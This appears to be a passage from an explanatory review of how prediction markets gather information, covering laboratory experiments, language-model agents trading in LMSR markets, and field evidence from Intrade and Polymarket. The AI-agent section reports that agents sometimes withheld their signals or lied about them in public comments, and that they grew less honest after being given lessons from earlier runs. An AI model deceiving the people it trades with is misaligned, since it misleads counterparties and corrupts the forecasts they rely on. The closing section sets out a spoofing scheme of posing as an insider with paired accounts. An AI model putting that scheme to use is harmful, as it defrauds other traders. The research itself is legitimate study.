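More delay without more bluffing is roughly what one would expect from Gao and colleagues' later proof that Alice waits when signals are independent, so the lack of extra bluffing counts less against the theory than it might seem to. The evidence on bluffing isn't entirely consistent, though. Jian's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Systems*, reported that traders in experiments Jian ran with Sami did bluff more when their signals were complements.

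Markets with a fixed sequence were also more accurate. One possible reason is that traders know which turn is their last, and honesty is best on that turn. If traders can trade at any time, someone may wait too long and miss the close. A simpler explanation is that a price is easier to interpret when you know who set it and what they had seen.

Jian and Sami found no significant difference between markets where people reported probabilities and markets where they traded shares. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but people could easily have found one more confusing. An operator can probably choose whichever form traders prefer.

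In most laboratory markets, people have traded with each other rather than through a scoring rule. In a classic 1988 design by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, an asset pays one of three amounts, depending on whether the state is X, Y or Z. If it is Z, half the traders learn that it isn't X and the other half that it isn't Y, so together they know the answer. This asset is separable, because anyone who has narrowed the payout to the two lowest amounts must value the asset below the middle amount, and anyone who has narrowed it to the two highest must value it above. Traders with different clues therefore can't all agree on a price.

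Plott and Sunder found that prices gathered the traders' information in some versions of the market but not in others. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* reports a failure to replicate their classic positive result. Page and Siemroth carried out a broader analysis of 664 experimental markets from five studies. They found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information, according to the summary in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026). These results suggest that people find it hard to infer each other's clues from prices. They don't contradict Ostrovsky's theorem, which doesn't cover this kind of exchange.

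### Traders who do not know the odds

Even a trader who reasons perfectly may lack precise probabilities. An ambiguity-averse trader considers a range of probabilities possible and judges each bet by the least favourable one, so the trader buys only if the price is below the whole range and sells only if the price is above it.

This can block a separable security. Suppose, for example, that three people each cast a vote and then trade once, in turn, on whether the majority voted yes. Each thinks the other two vote independently and have the same probability of voting yes, but knows only that this probability is between 25% and 75%. Someone who voted yes then puts the chance of a yes majority between 44% and 94%, and someone who voted no puts it between 6% and 56%.

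If the market opens at 0.50, that price lies inside both ranges. The first trader doesn't trade whatever their vote was, so the second learns nothing and doesn't trade either. The same goes for the third, so the price stays at 0.50.

If the market opens at 0.70, a first trader who voted no lowers the price to 0.56, while one who voted yes leaves it alone. Either way, the first trader's vote is revealed. The second trader either knows the result and moves the price to 0 or 1, or does nothing, which reveals a vote opposite to the first trader's. The third trader can then work out the result. Whether the market works therefore depends on the opening price, even though that price contains no information.

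Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis proved in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (2023) that separable securities can fail in this way and that the opening price can matter. Their laboratory experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects. To imitate an endless market, they gave trading a fixed probability of ending after each round, so no trader could know in advance which turn would be the last.

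They also define a narrower class, the strongly separable securities, which gather information even from ambiguity-averse traders. The voting example shows how a contract can do this. Suppose the market is on whether all three people voted yes. Anyone who voted no knows the answer and moves the price to 0, whatever the current price. A trader who does nothing therefore reveals a yes vote, so the third trader learns the result even if the market opens at 0.50.

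### Three AI agents in a market

Galanis replaced the people with AI agents, which are language models that the experimenter's software calls when it is their turn to trade. Three agents traded in a fixed order under the LMSR, with *b* = 100 pounds and 1,000 pounds each to spend. Three independent yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country would exceed a million, jointly determined whether the company would meet a profit target. The prompt explained the rules and listed how far various trades would move the price, so that arithmetic would not be the obstacle.

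The first run, in January 2026, covered 1,772 markets with four information structures. All four securities are separable.

| Structure | Each agent sees | The answer is yes if | Correct answer | Median final probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two signals are yes | Yes | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are yes | No | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are yes | Yes | 0.73 |
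| Very Hard | The two signals other than its own | Exactly two are yes | No | 0.50 |

The Medium and Hard markets have the same rule, but in the Medium markets the third agent's signal is "no". That agent knows the answer without looking at the price, and it always trades last. The Medium results are therefore weak evidence of whether agents can learn from prices.

The Very Hard structure is a version of a well-known puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat or dirty face but their own. All three signals are yes, so the correct answer is no. If everyone trades honestly, the agents can work this out as follows:

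1. The first agent sees two yeses and doesn't know its own signal, so it sets a price of 0.50. If it had seen two noes, it would have set 0, because at most one signal could then be yes. So everyone now knows that the second and third signals aren't both no.
2. The second agent also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.50. If it had seen that the third signal was no, it would have known that its own was yes. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1. So the third signal must be yes.
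3. The third agent sees that the other two signals are yes, and now knows that its own is too. It sets the price to 0.

The third agent has to learn from a price that doesn't move, by working out what the second agent would have done after that agent had worked out what the first would have done. Galanis reports that each model could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately. But none seems to have identified it in the market.

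The medians do not show how badly some markets failed. More than 19% of the Very Hard markets ended with a price that gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The agents lost an average of 46 pounds each, whereas they would have made 25 pounds each if every market had reached the right price. Models that scored higher on an index of standard tests had fewer of these failures, but capability made little difference to the median market.

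Every market with a given structure used the same signals, which complicates the comparison between structures. The answer was always yes in the Hard markets and always no in the Very Hard ones, so an agent that was simply inclined to buy yes-shares would look better in the Hard markets. The weakest teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 in both, so their apparent success in the Hard markets may have had little to do with reasoning.

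### Which models, and what stronger ones changed

The January teams used eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small models run locally, gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. Eight teams had three copies of one model, and four mixed models. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models available. Three teams had three copies of one model, and a fourth had one of each.

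The table shows how often the final price ended within 0.10 of the correct answer.

| Structure | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The stronger models did better in every structure except the Very Hard one. There, 66.0% of the April teams' markets ended close to 0.50 and 10.4% ended within 0.10 of the wrong answer, compared with 37.6% and 30.3% across all twelve January teams. A price of 0.50 is useless as a forecast, but it is less likely to mislead than a price near the wrong answer.

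People also find this kind of reasoning hard. Galanis cites an experiment by Kneeland in which 93% of people chose rationally, but only 44% also acted as if they expected others to be rational and to expect the same of others. The figure fell to 22% with one more step of reasoning. The AI agents' limits in early 2026 look similar, but models have improved quickly since then, so the April results may be out of date.

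### Three changes that made no difference

Ostrovsky's theorem implies that a separable security should reach the right price whether traders look ahead or care only about their current trade. Galanis therefore told some agents to maximize their profit in the current round and others to maximize it over all their remaining rounds. In half of the planned set-ups, agents could also post public comments. Economists call such comments cheap talk because they are free to post and need not be true. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, so each agent had one, two or three turns.

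None of these changes detectably affected the accuracy of the final price. This agrees with the theory, but the same result would be expected if the agents had ignored the instruction to look ahead. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small average effects of comments, but it can rule out only large effects of the instruction to look ahead.

The opening price (0.30, 0.50 or 0.70) had no clear effect on average either. In the Very Hard markets, though, the worst results were worse when the market opened at 0.30, the price closest to the correct answer. This may be because an honest first agent would then buy yes-shares until the price reached 0.50. If the others take the purchase as evidence for yes, without considering why it stopped at 0.50, they will push the price further in the wrong direction.

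Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets in which the prompt included the main lessons from the first run. The agents' forecasts did not improve. Their comments became less honest, perhaps because one of the lessons was that comments did not affect accuracy.

### Whether the agents planned ahead

Each agent also wrote a private note that it could read on later turns, so it could have carried out a plan over several rounds. The notes averaged 83.5 words and the public comments 40. Galanis treats this gap as a sign that agents were hoarding information. However, a note that has to justify a trade will naturally be longer than a remark to other traders.

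The rounds in which the agents revealed their signals are a better test. Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable of the eight January models, classified each public comment, including its own, as revealing the agent's signal, withholding it or lying about it. Agents were most secretive in round 1 and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end. This could reflect good planning, since an agent loses nothing by revealing its signal once it has no more trades to make.

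But the agents were also more open in round 6 when they knew the market would last nine rounds. Their odds of withholding or lying were about 46% lower than in round 1, even though the agent trading in round 6 would trade again in round 9. The first and second agents were not clearly more honest on their last turns, in rounds 7 and 8. Galanis concludes that the agents responded to round numbers that looked final instead of working backwards from their own last turn.

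The silence in rounds 7 and 8 is weak evidence, because an agent gains nothing by revealing its signal on its last turn. The openness in round 6 is harder to explain as good play, unless the price already reflected the agent's signal. The third agent always played rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern could partly reflect its position. Either way, the agents showed little sign of taking into account how many turns they had left.

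### From three traders back to two

These results bear only partly on the theory of Alice and Bob. In the three-trade game, Bob has to infer Alice's signal from her first price, and Alice then has to infer his signal from his price. Neither has to work out what a second trader learned from a first. The Easy markets are closest to this game, because the second agent can often work out the answer from its own signal and the first price. The failures in the Very Hard markets come from a longer chain of inferences than the two-trader game requires.

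The signals are independent in the first three structures, so the theory that treats several traders as one Bob applies, at least approximately. In the Very Hard structure, each signal is known to two agents, so what the agents know is neither independent nor conditionally independent. No structure has informative conditionally independent signals, for which the theory predicts immediate revelation, so the experiment can't compare substitutes with complements the way Jian and Sami did.

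The two-trader theory is also better tested on early prices than on final accuracy, where its predictions are less distinctive. When signals are independent, it predicts that traders wait but that the final price is right. In an Easy market that opens at 0.50, the agent whose signal reaches the price first earns an average of 13.08 pounds, the second 21.58 and the third 34.66. In a market with six or nine rounds, the second agent should therefore hold back until the first has made its last trade, and the third until both of the others have.

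The more capable teams don't seem to have done this. In the first three rounds of the Easy and Medium markets, their prices stayed close to the path honest traders would produce. If they were just bad at planning, that helped the operator, who got an accurate price early. A model that learned to plan might reach the same final price later.

### Who supplies the information in live markets

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows exactly what each trader knew. Bossaerts and co-authors tried to identify informed traders in LMSR field markets from their trading alone. According to Galanis, they found that informed traders were a small minority, and that only they earned the profits an informed trader should earn under the LMSR. Markets with such traders also forecast better than markets without them.

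This makes a model with very few informed traders more realistic than it seems. The comparison between markets is less conclusive, because informed people may prefer to trade on questions that are easier to forecast. In a live market, Bob also can't be sure that Alice is one of the few informed traders.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined two years of transactions in a 2012 US presidential election market on Intrade, an exchange where people traded with each other. They found that traders in this market used many different strategies. An earlier version of the paper, *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, reports that most people who bet on a candidate always bet in the same direction.

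Someone who bluffs and then corrects the price has to trade in both directions, so bluffing of the kind in the three-trade game can't have been common, at least within single accounts. One-way trading doesn't look much like honest updating either, because traders who shared a prior and learned from prices would sometimes buy and sometimes sell as news came in. Many of these traders probably just had a favourite. The earlier paper also found signs that one large trader was trying to manipulate the price.

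### Random shocks to 817 markets

In the standard model, Bob corrects a misleading price because he profits from doing so. To test how well live markets correct prices, Rasooly and Rozzi made trades in 817 markets and then recorded the prices every hour. They chose the trades at random, so the trades contained no information about the events.

The effects faded over time but were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to shift in markets with more traders or more trading, and in those where people could look up a probability from another source.

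One reason for the slow recovery may be that correcting a small error earns little. Suppose an LMSR market with *b* = 100 dollars stands at 0.55 and Bob knows that the right price is 0.50. He expects to earn 50 cents by correcting it, which is hardly worth the time it takes to check the price. The other reason is that traders treat the distorted price as information, because they can't tell that a random trade caused it.

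That second reason also limits what the experiment shows about bluffing. Bob would be wrong to dismiss every surprising trade, because some are informed. In equilibrium, he weights each price by how informative it is on average, and a random intruder from outside the equilibrium can still mislead him.

### Exchanges without a scoring rule

The largest prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, use order books instead of a scoring rule. Traders post offers to buy or sell a number of shares at a set price, and a trade happens when someone accepts an offer. Market makers are traders who post offers both to buy and to sell. Unlike the operator of an LMSR, they expect to profit.

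This changes how information gets into the price. Suppose a yes-or-no event has even odds, and news is about to raise the probability to 0.70 or lower it to 0.30. If a market maker offers yes-shares at 0.60 before the news, informed traders will buy them only if the news is good, and the market maker will lose 10 cents a share. To avoid these losses, the market maker must sell at 0.70 or more and buy at 0.30 or less. But then someone who learns that the probability is 0.70 has nothing to gain from trading. In an LMSR market that opened at 0.50, with *b* = 100, the same person would earn $8.23 on average by moving the price to 0.70.

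In the model in *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026), market makers make their money from people who overreact to news, for instance by paying 0.80 for a yes-share that is worth 0.70 after the news. If an order book and an LMSR run side by side on the same event, informed traders go to the LMSR. The order book may then have much more trading even though the information comes from the LMSR.

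Zang and colleagues support the first half of this account with about a day of data from Polymarket's five-minute contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall. The data cover 738,393 trades in 275 markets. Established market makers received 91.4% of their profit when the contracts settled and the rest from buying and selling beforehand. So they made money mainly by holding underpriced shares to the end, as the model predicts, and not from the gap between their buying and selling prices.

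The second half remains untested because neither this sample nor the wider Polymarket record they use includes an LMSR. A five-minute bet on Bitcoin is also very different from a market on a product launch, where a few people may have important private evidence for weeks.

Order books also work poorly for events with many outcomes. Exchanges usually give each outcome its own yes-or-no book, and nothing forces the prices to add up to 1, as they always do under the LMSR. Zang and colleagues reconstructed 16,036 such events and calculated the cost of buying a yes-share in every outcome, a bundle that always pays 1 dollar. Their estimates imply that the bundle costs about 10 cents more with ten outcomes than with two. Almost all of the increase comes from the market makers' markups, which add up across the books.

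The two-trader results therefore need care when applied to an exchange. Much of the theory assumes that Alice and Bob divide a fixed subsidy, so one gains whatever the other loses. On an exchange, either can also profit from a third person who knows less. The price may change between Alice's trade and Bob's, and her trade shows only which of the available offers she was willing to accept. But a trader who can trade again later may still gain by misleading others first.

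### Pretending to have inside information

In *Guessing Games*, Sethi describes how this could work on Polymarket, where every transaction is public but most traders' identities are not known even to the exchange. In January 2026, one account made more than $400,000 from a stake of $32,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would be removed. The account had opened only a couple of weeks earlier and had bet only on Venezuela, so many people suspected an insider. Tools now search for such accounts so that others can copy their bets before the price moves.

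A trader can profit by posing as an insider if other people copy anyone who looks like one. The trader opens a new account, makes a few large, oddly specific bets, and waits for others to follow. Once the followers have raised the price, the trader uses a second account to bet the other way. The first account shows a loss, which hides the profit in the second.

Sethi's example is an account that opened on 14 January and spent over 40,000 dollars betting that the United States would strike Iran that day. It bought about 250,000 yes-shares at an average of 15.6 cents. While it was trading, the price rose as high as 55 cents, and more than 5.5 million shares changed hands. There was no strike, and the shares became worthless. But if the same person had also bought 100,000 no-shares when yes-shares were at 40 cents, they would have made 40,000 dollars on those, about enough to cover the loss,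 and any further bets against a strike would have brought a net profit.

There is no evidence that this second account existed. Sethi thinks the trader quite likely learned of a real plan and did not know the attack had been called off. The public record looks the same either way, which is what would make the trick possible.

In the theory's terms, this is a bluff aimed at a Bob who doesn't know Alice's strategy. If he knew it, he would allow for the fakes and follow a suspicious account only as far as such accounts are right on average. In the standard model, Bob also knows who made each trade, so he could tell that the person now selling had been buying earlier. Separate accounts hide this from him. Smart and colleagues found in simulations that a large bettor's influence lasted longer when others followed the price, and an account that attracts copycats creates that condition itself.

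Regulated exchanges such as Kalshi ban this practice, which is a form of spoofing. Nobody knows how common it is on Polymarket, and it is unclear whether traders will learn to discount it correctly. Sethi illustrates the difficulty with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to half the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but the winning number is often in the high teens because most people reason only a few steps ahead. A trader deciding whether to copy a suspicious account has a similar problem, because the right choice depends on how many others are copying, faking or watching for fakes, and the equilibrium may not predict that well.
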